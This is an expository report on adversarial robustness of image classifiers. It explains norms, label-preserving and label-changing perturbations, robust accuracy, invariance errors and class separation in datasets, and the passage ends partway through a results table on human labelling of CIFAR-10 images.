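# Label-preserving and label-changing image perturbations: telling safe from unsafe directions in image classifiers

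## Images, true labels and perturbations

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, such as goldfinch or container ship. A photograph of a goldfinch still shows a goldfinch after a little noise or blur is added, so a robust classifier should still classify it as one. If someone replaces the bird with a piece of fruit, the classifier's output should change. People can usually tell at a glance whether an altered picture still shows the same thing, but robustness researchers have to decide this by calculation for huge numbers of pictures that nobody will look at, and they have no fully reliable rule for doing so.

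### Pictures as lists of numbers

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image has three numbers for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. ImageNet-1k, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is a standard test for classifiers. Classifiers for it usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files typically store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

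A perturbation δ is a list of numbers the same length as the image x. Adding the two lists number by number gives the altered image x + δ. Perturbations include large changes as well as faint noise. For example, subtracting a photograph of a goldfinch from a photograph of a ship gives a perturbation that turns the goldfinch photograph into the ship photograph.

A norm expresses the size of a perturbation δ as a single number. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that change. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ belong to the family ‖δ‖p = (Σ|δi|^p)^(1/p) for p ≥ 1, in which a larger p gives more weight to the biggest changes. ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows, where only the biggest change counts. ℓ0 is called a norm but is not strictly one, because doubling every change does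 not double the count.

We can compute all three using a four-pixel grey image, x = (0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8), and compare two perturbations of it, a and b.

| | Perturbation a | Perturbation b |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | (−0.15, −0.15, −0.15, −0.15) |
| Altered image | (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8) | (0.05, 0.45, 0.65, 0.65) |
| ℓ0 | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ2 | √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 | √(4 × 0.15²) = 0.3 |
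| ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 0.15 |

The change b is larger by pixel count but smaller by the other two norms. The gap between norms widens with the number of pixels. A common limit for ImageNet is an ℓ∞ norm of 4/255, which lets each number in the image change by at most four of its 255 steps. If all 150,528 numbers change by the full amount, the ℓ2 norm is about 6.1.

### The true label, and what changes it

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score, h(x), which can be wrong. The true label is the class to which the image really belongs. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) writes the rule that assigns it as a function h\*, the true labelling function. Nobody can write down h\* for photographs, so human labellers stand in for it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity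 to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls the rule an oracle and simulates it by asking several people to label each altered image. The paper counts a label as changed only if more than 70% of those people agree on a new one.

Their oracle also has a "garbage class" for pictures that people cannot label at all, such as a digit buried under static. Muthukumar and colleagues' h\* instead gives every image in its domain an ordinary label. This difference matters for heavily degraded photographs, which must either have an ordinary label or fall outside the domain of h\*.

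A perturbation is *safe*, or label-preserving, if h\*(x + δ) = h\*(x), and *unsafe*, or label-changing, if the two labels differ. Neither definition depends on a classifier. In the four-pixel example, suppose people call an image "light" when its numbers add up to more than 2 and "dark" otherwise. The original image adds up to 2.4, so it is light. Perturbation a lowers the sum to 2.3, so the image stays light and a is safe. Perturbation b lowers it to 1.8, which makes the image dark, so b is unsafe even though it is smaller than a in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

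The usual examples of safe perturbations with large norms are common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, which cameras, weather and file formats cause. ImageNet-C, the standard test set for them, applies 19 styles of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Researchers score a classifier by its average accuracy over styles and severities, with no adversary choosing the worst case. Muthukumar and colleagues class these corruptions as safe.

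A direction u is a list of changes with ℓ2 norm 1, so t·u is a step of length t. Muthukumar and colleagues call u an *unsafe direction* at x if some step along it, within the range of valid images, reaches an image with a different true label. Shorter steps along u may leave the true label unchanged. In the example, b points along u = (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and a step of length t lowers the sum by 2t, so the label flips at t = 0.2. A step of 0.1 along u is therefore a safe perturbation, but b, a step of 0.3, is unsafe. Perturbation a points along (0.6, 0, −0.8, 0), which is a safe direction. Valid steps along it end at t = 1, when the third pixel reaches zero, and the sum is then still 2.2.

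Muthukumar and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a rose hip, which still shows a rose hip after a short step along one direction but shows something else after a longer step along the same direction. The step length needed to change what the picture shows varies with the direction and the image.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. The perturbation is usually safe and very small. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the first adversarial examples for ImageNet were indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye. Attackers commonly find adversarial examples by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes which small change to each pixel value would most increase the classifier's loss (its penalty for a wrong or hesitant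 answer), takes a step in that direction, trims the total perturbation back to the permitted size, and repeats.

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, runs this attack inside the training loop. For each training image x with label y, the procedure searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss L the most, then adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, express the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

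min over θ of the average, over (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network and S is the set of permitted perturbations. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, S usually contains every δ with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8/255. The label y is that of the original image, and it stays the same however δ changes the image.

The defence reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinarily trained networks of matching architecture and found that the robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

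### Threat models and robust accuracy

Limiting a norm is one way to specify which perturbations a classifier must withstand. Muthukumar and colleagues generalize this idea. A *threat function* d assigns each image x and perturbation δ a non-negative number meant to measure how close δ comes to changing the true label. A *threat model* (d, ε) adds a threshold ε, and its permitted set S(x, d, ε) contains every δ with d(x, δ) ≤ ε. If d is a norm, the permitted set is the same for every image. Other threat functions, such as projected displacement, give each image its own set. Projected displacement measures how far a perturbation moves the image along unsafe directions estimated from training images.

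*Robust accuracy* is then the probability, over test images x, that

h(x + δ) = h\*(x) for every δ in S(x, d, ε).

For the threat functions discussed here, the set of permitted perturbations includes δ = 0, so the classifier must label the unaltered image correctly and give the same label under every other perturbation in the set.

Checking exactly whether any permitted δ changes the classifier's answer is in general computationally intractable, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains. Researchers therefore run an attack and report the share of images on which it fails. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed on more images. Some methods prove a lower bound by certifying images for which no permitted perturbation changes the answer, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*,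 warn that certificates often greatly underestimate robustness.

For a long time, weak attacks made defences look more robust than they were. Croce and Hein (2020) addressed this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, another searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, and the last needs only the classifier's outputs. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but two models, and lower by more than 10% for 13 of them.

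RobustBench is a public leaderboard and model collection that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its CIFAR-10 list shows an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% robust accuracy, while the best robust model has 73.71% robust accuracy. Bunzel counted 186 robust models across four of the site's lists in July 2026, none newer than 2024. The leading ImageNet model had 78.80% accuracy on clean images and 62.12% under AutoAttack at the 4/255 limit. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the model uses an add-on called MeanSparse, and a more specialised attack lowered another MeanSparse model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.28% to 73.10%.

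### Stability is not correctness

Robust accuracy compares the classifier's answer on the altered image with h\*(x), the true label of the original image, rather than with h\*(x + δ), the true label of the altered image. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore describe it as a measure of stability rather than correctness. If every permitted perturbation is safe, the two labels are the same and the distinction doesn't matter. RobustBench relies on the labels being the same. Croce and colleagues take its perturbation limits from earlier papers, where they were chosen so that the true label "should stay the same".

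The four-pixel image shows what happens when the assumption fails. With ℓ2 as the threat function and a threshold of 0.4, the permitted set includes perturbation b, which has length 0.3 and changes the image's true label from "light" to "dark". Robust accuracy counts a classifier as correct on this image only if it outputs "light" throughout the set, even where the true label is "dark". The true labelling function fails this test, so a perfect classifier cannot have perfect robust accuracy under this threat model.

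Real benchmarks have this problem too. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate, from a small study with human labellers, that about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images AutoAttack produces no longer match the label the benchmark counts as correct. The mismatch can be far larger under looser limits on perturbation size. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits by hand, and a classifier with a certified robust accuracy of 87% agreed with people on only 12% of them.

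Stable models can also draw the boundaries between classes in different places than people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. The classifiers used to make the images matched the human choices about half the time, as expected, since the two in each pair gave opposite answers and only one could match. A better comparison comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Because the images were synthesized to produce disagreement, rather than made by slightly perturbing originals, the results are evidence about where the models' class boundaries lie, but not about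 what share of the perturbations in a permitted set is unsafe.

### Two kinds of error

For an image that a classifier gets right, a perturbation can have four outcomes.

| | True label stays the same (safe perturbation) | True label changes (unsafe perturbation) |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer stays the same** | Correct | *Invariance error*, which robust accuracy rewards |
| **Answer changes** | *Sensitivity error*, which robust accuracy penalises | Correct if the new answer matches the new label; robust accuracy penalises it anyway |

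Definitions in the literature differ slightly. Tramèr and colleagues count any change in the classifier's answer within the norm limit as a sensitivity failure and only assume that the true label is unchanged. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) makes the unchanged label part of the definition, and this report does the same. For invariance errors, Tramèr and colleagues also require the altered image to belong to some real class, so a classifier that still answers "3" after the digit has turned into noise has not made an invariance error.

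A classifier can avoid sensitivity errors entirely by making invariance errors instead. Jacobsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. No perturbation can change its output, so it makes no sensitivity errors, but it makes an invariance error whenever a perturbation turns an image of that class into something else. Its robust accuracy would still be poor, because it is right about only one class. Invariance errors are harder to detect in a classifier that is accurate on ordinary photographs but keeps the same output over a slightly too large region around each one.

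## Theory: why one fixed distance cannot separate safe from unsafe changes

Tramèr and colleagues show that lowering a norm threshold cannot fully separate safe perturbations from unsafe ones. Some perturbations that change a photograph's true label are much smaller than others that preserve it. A threshold low enough to exclude every unsafe perturbation therefore also excludes many safe ones, and a classifier can fail on those without losing any robust accuracy.

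### The smallest label-changing perturbation

For an image x with true label y, Tramèr and colleagues define

ε\*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which h\*(x + δ) is an ordinary class other than y.

Perturbations that produce a picture nobody can label don't count towards ε\*(x), because they lead to the garbage class. The four-pixel image used earlier has a sum of 2.4, and people call it dark once the sum falls to 2. In the ℓ2 norm, the smallest perturbation that does this lowers all four pixels by 0.1, so ε\*(x) = 0.2. In the ℓ∞ norm ε\*(x) is 0.1, and in the ℓ0 norm it is 1, because darkening a single pixel by 0.4 is enough.

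Perturbation a from the same example is safe, yet its ℓ2 norm is 0.5, two and a half times ε\*(x). Tramèr and colleagues call this *distance-oracle misalignment*. They define a distance as aligned with the true labels if, for every image x, every image with the same label as x is closer to x than every image with a different label, and misaligned otherwise.

Suppose we train a classifier to keep its answer for x under every perturbation with norm at most ε. If ε is smaller than ε\*(x), none of these perturbations turns x into another class, but the training doesn't constrain the classifier's answers under larger ones. The classifier may therefore change its answer under perturbation a, which would be a sensitivity error. If ε is at least ε\*(x), some permitted perturbation turns x into an image of another class, and a classifier that meets the training goal gives that image the label of x,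 which is an invariance error.

A classifier trained with a small radius might still classify perturbation a correctly, since nothing in its training prevents that. But with a large radius, every classifier that meets the goal at x makes the invariance error.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19. They then added random noise of the same norm to the original photograph, and they describe that noise as imperceptible. A classifier whose prediction stays the same under every perturbation of norm 19 would give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch. In another pair of images, replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took a perturbation of norm 22.

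A change that hides an object can have the same ℓ2 norm as a small change to every pixel. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, changing every value in a 37 × 37 patch by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 19. The patch covers less than 3% of the image but is large enough to hide a small bird. A change with the same norm, spread evenly over the whole image, alters each value by only about 0.05. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the conflict will arise in any dataset with small objects, because a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm can cover them.

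The pineapple edit far exceeds the usual ImageNet limits, so it does not show that they are too loose. The common ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of at most about 6.1. For the ℓ∞ norm, Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Co and colleagues in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print. Shower curtain is also an ImageNet class, and people see no meaning in random noise of that size. But 16/255 is four times the usual limit. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the conflict was not yet apparent on ImageNet because nobody could train ImageNet models with more than negligible robustness. Models have improved a great deal since then, but mostly at small limits, where this argument is weakest.

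### A perfect distance would already be a classifier

Replacing the norm with a distance better suited to images does not make the problem easier. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always gives the true label.

Anyone with an aligned distance could build a perfect classifier from one correctly labelled image per class, which for ImageNet-1k means 1,000 images. The classifier gives each new picture the label of the nearest of these images. This nearest-neighbour rule never makes a mistake, because alignment guarantees that the example from the right class is nearer than the other 999. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier assigns them the same class and to 1 if it doesn't.

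The argument applies equally to perceptual distances and to threat functions such as projected displacement, because it doesn't depend on the special properties of norms. The distance from x to x′ can even differ from the distance from x′ to x. No such distance or threat function can be perfectly aligned on photographs unless it contains a perfect classifier of photographs.

The lemma does not rule out that aligned distances exist, and for easy tasks they are easy to write down. In the four-pixel example, it is enough to check whether the two sums fall on the same side of 2. The lemma also does not measure how bad a misaligned distance is. A distance is misaligned whether it puts one pair of images in a million in the wrong order or half of them, though in the first case it could still be very useful.

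Alignment is also a stricter condition than most robustness tests need. An aligned distance must place a photograph of a different goldfinch, taken from another angle against another background, closer to the original photograph than the pineapple edit is. A researcher testing whether a classifier withstands noise, blur and small edits needs a distance that correctly orders only those kinds of changes. The lemma rules out a perfect, general distance, but a distance could still be approximately aligned for a limited family of perturbations.

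### Features that are too robust

A classifier trained with too large a radius gives wrong answers on some altered images, yet it can do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small artificial task. A hidden variable z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 2 numbers, called features:

- x₁ = z/2.
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
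- x₃ to x₍d₊₂₎ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

The true label is the sign of x₁. Since x₁ is always +1/2 or −1/2, no perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm below 1/2 can change the true label. The constant k controls how much the other features reveal about z. k is large for inputs in general, and at k = 100, x₂ matches z only 50.5% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues assume that the people who build a dataset discard odd cases, which lowers k to 1 + α for some small α, and mislabel a small fraction of the rest. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches z 95.5% of the time, so it predicts z well within the dataset even though it barely does so in general.

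A classifier can be too sensitive in this task if it relies on the many weak features. For example, with d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, a classifier could output the sign of 4x₁ + (x₃ + x₄ + …)/100. This total has mean 3z and variance 1.1, so its sign agrees with the true label 99.8% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 against z moves the total by 6.24, and agreement drops to about 0.1%. The true label does not change, because 0.06 is far below 1/2. The shift needed to flip the classifier's output is of order 1/√d, so it shrinks as the number of weak features grows.

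The distribution that Tramèr and colleagues define does not imply their claim that a weighted sum of this kind is the most accurate classifier on the tidied data. In that distribution, x₁ determines z exactly, so sign(x₁) is already as accurate as any classifier can be, and it withstands every perturbation below 1/2. The over-sensitive classifier appears only if the learner cannot rely on x₁ alone. They suggest a suitable change in a footnote, defining x₁ so that certain kinds of classifier have trouble learning it.

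The over-invariant classifier, which needs no such repair, outputs the sign of x₂ and ignores everything else. On the tidied data with α = 0.1, it agrees with the true label 95.5% of the time. Since x₂ is always +1 or −1, no perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.99 can change its output, so its robust accuracy at that radius is also about 95%. The correct rule, sign(x₁), has a robust accuracy of zero at that radius, because a perturbation only slightly above 1/2 changes the sign of x₁. That perturbation also changes the true label, but the over-invariant classifier's output stays the same. Outside the dataset, at k = 100, this classifier is right only 50.5% of the time, even without an attack.

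Ordinary test data do not expose the fault because they come from the same tidied collection as the training data. A test example can reveal the difference between x₁ and x₂ only if the two disagree, and the tidying removed most such examples. Tramèr and colleagues point to a similar feature in MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The number of bright pixels presumably has little to do with whether people see an 8, but it predicts MNIST 8s fairly well, and ℓ∞ noise of 0.4 does not destroy it. MNIST digits are also centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an endless supply of them might contain none of the in-between images that would show an over-robust classifier to be wrong.

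Researchers who know which features are irrelevant can randomise them during training. In the artificial task, this forces the classifier to use x₁. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST by rotating and shifting the digits as well as adding worst-case noise. These models agreed with people more often on images whose true label had changed, but those trained with large radii still did worse than an undefended model.

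### Counting errors against the right label

Some theorists have changed the definition of robustness instead. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) compares two ways to count an error at x. Robust accuracy uses the *constant-in-the-ball* definition, in which h\*(x) is the right answer for every image within the radius. The *exact-in-the-ball* definition uses the true label of each image z in that radius, h\*(z).

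The choice matters more as the radius grows. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains that when the radius covers the whole space, a constant function minimises constant-in-the-ball error, while the true labelling function minimises exact-in-the-ball error. Muthukumar and colleagues instead count a perturbation as adversarial only if it leaves the true label unchanged, so the true labelling function has no adversarial perturbations. Their definition excludes unsafe perturbations, whereas exact-in-the-ball error also counts invariance errors.

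The exact-in-the-ball definition is impractical for photographs because measuring the error requires the true label of every altered image within the radius. Constant-in-the-ball error requires only one true label per test image. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) recommends the constant version where a wide gap separates the classes and the exact version where much of the data lies close to the boundary between them. Another approach is to choose the permitted set for each image so that it contains only safe perturbations.

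### A separate radius for each input

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) works out how a fixed radius affects the best possible classifier in one dimension. In one example, inputs are numbers between −1 and 1. Those from −1/4 to 1/4 belong to a middle class, which makes up 10% of the data, and the rest belong to an outer class. The data are spread evenly within each class. A classifier that switches class at −1/4 and 1/4 makes no errors on unaltered inputs.

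With a fixed radius ε below 1/8, the classifier with the lowest robust error shrinks the region it labels "middle" by ε on each side. The outer class is denser near the border, so this prevents more errors on outer points than it adds on middle ones. Every middle point within 2ε of a border then counts as an error, and these points make up 4ε/5 of all data. At ε = 1/8 the error reaches 10%, the same as labeling every point "outer". From there on, an optimal classifier predicts "outer" everywhere, although half of the middle points are more than 1/8 from any border.

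*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) gives an even simpler case. Two points with opposite labels lie less than r apart, and each makes up half of the data. With radius r, the correct classifier has a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that gives every input the same label has the lowest possible robust error, 50%. A radius can also be too small. In a second example, one pair of oppositely labeled points is 0.2 apart and another is 1.1 apart. The close pair limits a fixed radius to 0.1, so a classifier can count as robust even if its boundary passes only 0.1 from a point in the other pair, where a much wider margin was possible.

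Chowdhury and Urner's solution starts from the *Bayes optimal classifier*, which picks the most probable class at each point where data occur. This classifier is undefined elsewhere, so they extend it by giving each remaining point the label of the nearest class region. They call the result the *margin-canonical Bayes predictor*. For each input x, they take the largest ball around x in which this predictor assigns a single label. A classifier's *adaptive robust loss* at x is 1 if it mislabels x or assigns a different label anywhere inside that ball, and 0 otherwise.

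Giving each point its own radius removes the conflict in Frank's example. The point 0 gets a radius of 0.25, the point 0.2 gets 0.05, and the point 0.6 gets 0.35. The correct classifier is constant on each ball, so its adaptive robust loss is zero. The classifier that predicts "outer" everywhere now incurs a loss on the entire middle class, which is 10% of the data. In general, the margin-canonical predictor's adaptive robust loss equals its ordinary error, so requiring adaptive robustness never reduces its accuracy.

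Nobody knows the Bayes optimal classifier for real data, so Chowdhury and Urner also define a version that uses only training examples. Each example gets a ball whose radius is c times the distance to the nearest example with a different label. If c is at most 1/2, balls with different labels cannot overlap, because two examples with different labels at distance D have radii of at most D/2. Chowdhury and Urner prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on extra points from these balls still approaches zero error as the dataset grows, if the labels contain no randomness. The number of examples in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so the guarantee is irrelevant in practice for images with 150,528 numbers. They published a fuller version of the paper in 2022 as *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

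Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently reached a similar idea. Their *neighbourhood-preserving Bayes optimal classifier* also labels points outside the data by the nearest class region, but the permitted region V_x contains every point closer to x than to any part of the data with the opposite label, rather than a ball around x. In Frank's example, the region for x = 0.2 runs from −0.025 to 0.225, reaching much further towards the centre of the class than towards the nearby border.

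They prove that this classifier keeps its answer throughout V_x without losing accuracy. Every point in V_x is closer to x than to the opposite class. Because x lies in its own class region, the point is also closer to that region, so the classifier gives it the same label as x. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on larger regions everywhere at once, although some may be robust on larger regions in particular places. As the number of training examples n grows, classifiers that take a vote among the k nearest examples approach this ideal if k grows faster than log n but much more slowly than n. Ordinary accuracy does not require k to grow faster than log n.

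Both proposals rely on the nearest examples of another class to mark where the label changes, but a tidied dataset may contain no examples near that point. For example, if we keep only x₁ and x₂ from the overly-robust features model and tidying removes every case in which they disagree, the remaining inputs are (1/2, 1) and (−1/2, −1), which are 2 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Half of that distance gives each input a radius of 1, but the true label changes once x₁ moves by more than 1/2. The adaptive radius is therefore twice what it should be, and we could not detect the error from the data.

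### How much a small fixed radius costs

Theory suggests that a fixed radius does little harm while it is small compared with the gaps between classes. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies two-class problems in which the classifier can take any shape. It proves that a fixed radius ε moves the optimal boundary by at most a constant times ε if the original boundary is smooth, and by at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. In Frank's example, the boundary moves by exactly ε until the radius reaches 1/8, much like the smooth case. However, the constant for smooth boundaries grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, so the bound is too loose to be useful for photographs.

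The conflict does not disappear entirely with more data. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies a range of radii at which no method can learn at the best possible rate for both ordinary accuracy and robustness. In one of its examples, achieving the best rate for ordinary accuracy raises the excess robust error by a factor of order n^(1/24), where n is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, that factor is about 1.8 for a million examples. Both kinds of excess error still shrink to zero as n grows, so the conflict only slows learning, and fairly mildly.

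Practical methods have also begun to vary perturbation size from image to image. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, but used smaller perturbations for images whose predicted class could already be changed by an attack of under 0.8/255. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and with a suitable reduction clean accuracy rose. Reducing the perturbations for all other images made the network much less robust. These results concern images near the network's own decision boundary, which may be far from any real change of class.

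Randomized smoothing certifies robustness by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the most common answer. Low noise works best for certifying small radii and high noise for large ones, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level depend on the input. The paper proves that the certificates remain valid as long as the noise level is constant in a neighbourhood of each input. At a radius of 0.75, its method improved on earlier input-dependent ones by 20% in relative terms. Like robust accuracy, these certificates concern whether predictions are stable, not whether they are correct.

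### A ball has the same radius in every direction

Giving each image its own radius resolves conflicts between images, such as a goldfinch that fills the frame and one that is a small patch of yellow. But the conflict that Tramèr and colleagues describe remains, because it arises within a single image. A ball has the same radius in every direction, so the nearest unsafe perturbation limits how far it can extend in all of them. For the goldfinch photograph, ε\*(x) is at most 19, so a ball that excludes unsafe perturbations must have a radius below 19, which also excludes invisible noise of norm 19.

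Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's regions extend further in some directions than in others, but they still depend on a single distance chosen in advance. If that distance is the ℓ2 norm, it gives the same misleading comparison between a patch of fruit and faint noise.

We could avoid this by scoring each perturbation as its length divided by the length at which the label first changes in that direction. In the four-pixel example, perturbation b scores 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, while a, which points in a safe direction, scores 0. A threshold just below 1 separates safe from unsafe perturbations here, which no ℓ2 threshold can do. For photographs, computing this score would require the true label along every line through the image, so projected displacement uses estimated directions.

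Work on robustness certificates has also started to consider direction. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) replaces the ℓ2 ball with an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions in which neighbouring data points vary most. The aim is to keep predictions stable under natural changes, such as a slightly larger or smaller lesion in an X-ray. But images also vary in ways that change the correct label. A long axis may lead to a larger lesion or to a different diagnosis, and a researcher cannot tell which from the amount of variation alone.

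## Measured distances between classes in image datasets

A classifier can give the same prediction within a fixed radius of each image without losing accuracy if images of different classes are always more than twice that radius apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) tested four standard datasets, and all four met this condition after a few faulty images were removed. However, a dataset contains only a small sample of the pictures that could lie between two classes.

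### The nearest image of another class

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training and test image to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest train-train and test-train distances they found. It also gives half of each train-train distance, which is the largest radius at which balls around differently labelled training images do not overlap.

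| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest train-train distance | Half of that distance | Smallest test-train distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad classes, such as cat and dog. Yang and colleagues shrank its images to 64 × 64 pixels.

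The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. One picture appears twice in the SVHN training set, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, which would make the smallest distance zero. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one very noisy image from the set of 73,257. In Restricted ImageNet they found two very noisy images and three pairs of duplicates, each with one copy labelled cat and the other dog.

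### From separated classes to a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues call a data distribution *r-separated* if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that for such a distribution there is a classifier that labels every image correctly and still gives the same label under perturbations of size up to r.

The proof uses a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest image, where "nearest" ranges over every image the distribution can produce. Take an image x of class y and a perturbation δ smaller than r. The altered image x + δ is less than r away from class y, since x itself belongs to that class. An image of any other class is at least 2r from x, so by the triangle inequality it is more than 2r − r = r from x + δ. Class y is therefore the nearest, and the classifier's answer stays the same. (At exactly r the two distances can tie.)

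In all four datasets, half the smallest distance between classes is larger than the usual attack radius. Yang and colleagues conclude that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on this kind of data, and that the accuracy lost in adversarial training comes from current training methods. To show that a neural network can represent such a classifier, they trained one with access to the CIFAR-10 test images. It classified all of them correctly, and 99.99% were still classified correctly under a PGD attack of radius 0.031.

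Networks trained without the test images fell far short of this. An adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 93% of CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% of test images. The best method in that comparison reached 48.6% on the test images, or 52.3% when Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A gap this large suggests that the methods generalise poorly, but it does not show whether the true label stays the same throughout a ball of radius r.

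### What the distances leave out

The theorem applies to every image a distribution can produce, but the measurements cover only collected images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that any closer pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those sets should still be possible.

A control experiment in the same paper suggests that much of the separation has little to do with classes. Randomly relabelling the CIFAR-10 images reduced the smallest train-train distance from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still twice the 0.062 needed for the usual radius. The theorem would therefore guarantee a robust classifier for these images even though their labels are meaningless. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image barely changed, from 0.479 with the real labels to 0.476 with random ones.

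The choice of norm contributes to this, because two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot at some pixel, which is enough to make their ℓ∞ distance large. The effect is extreme for MNIST, whose pixels are almost all black or white. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The pair with the fewest differing pixels was a 3 and a 7, which differ in only 63 of 784 pixels but have an ℓ∞ distance of 1.0, the largest possible.

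As with Chowdhury and Urner's adaptive radii, the dataset may contain no images near the point where the label changes. The distance to the nearest image of another class is therefore only an upper bound on ε\*(x), the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation. This bound can be loose. In MNIST, half the smallest distance between images of different classes is 0.369, but when Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 digits by at most 0.3, people agreed on a new digit for 21 of them. A classifier that gave each image its original label for all changes up to 0.369 would misclassify all 21.

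Yang and colleagues find the separation between classes encouraging, but Tramèr and colleagues see a danger in it because wide gaps in the training data let a network learn to ignore changes large enough to alter the true label.

### Small changes to CIFAR-10 images

For CIFAR-10, the theorem's radius is 0.106. Tramèr and colleagues report that ℓ∞ noise of 25/255, or 0.098, can reliably fool human labellers on this dataset, which would mean that labels can change within that radius. They cite *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018), which used a slightly larger limit of 0.1, still below 0.106.

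Sharif and colleagues picked 100 test images that a robust network classified correctly and used a PGD attack on the network to make two altered versions of each. After each attack step, they adjusted the first version to look more like the original and the second to look less like it, using a standard score of structural similarity. Three separate groups of people, 99 in all, then chose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes for each image they saw and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

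| Images shown | Answers matching the original label | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91% | 4.45 |
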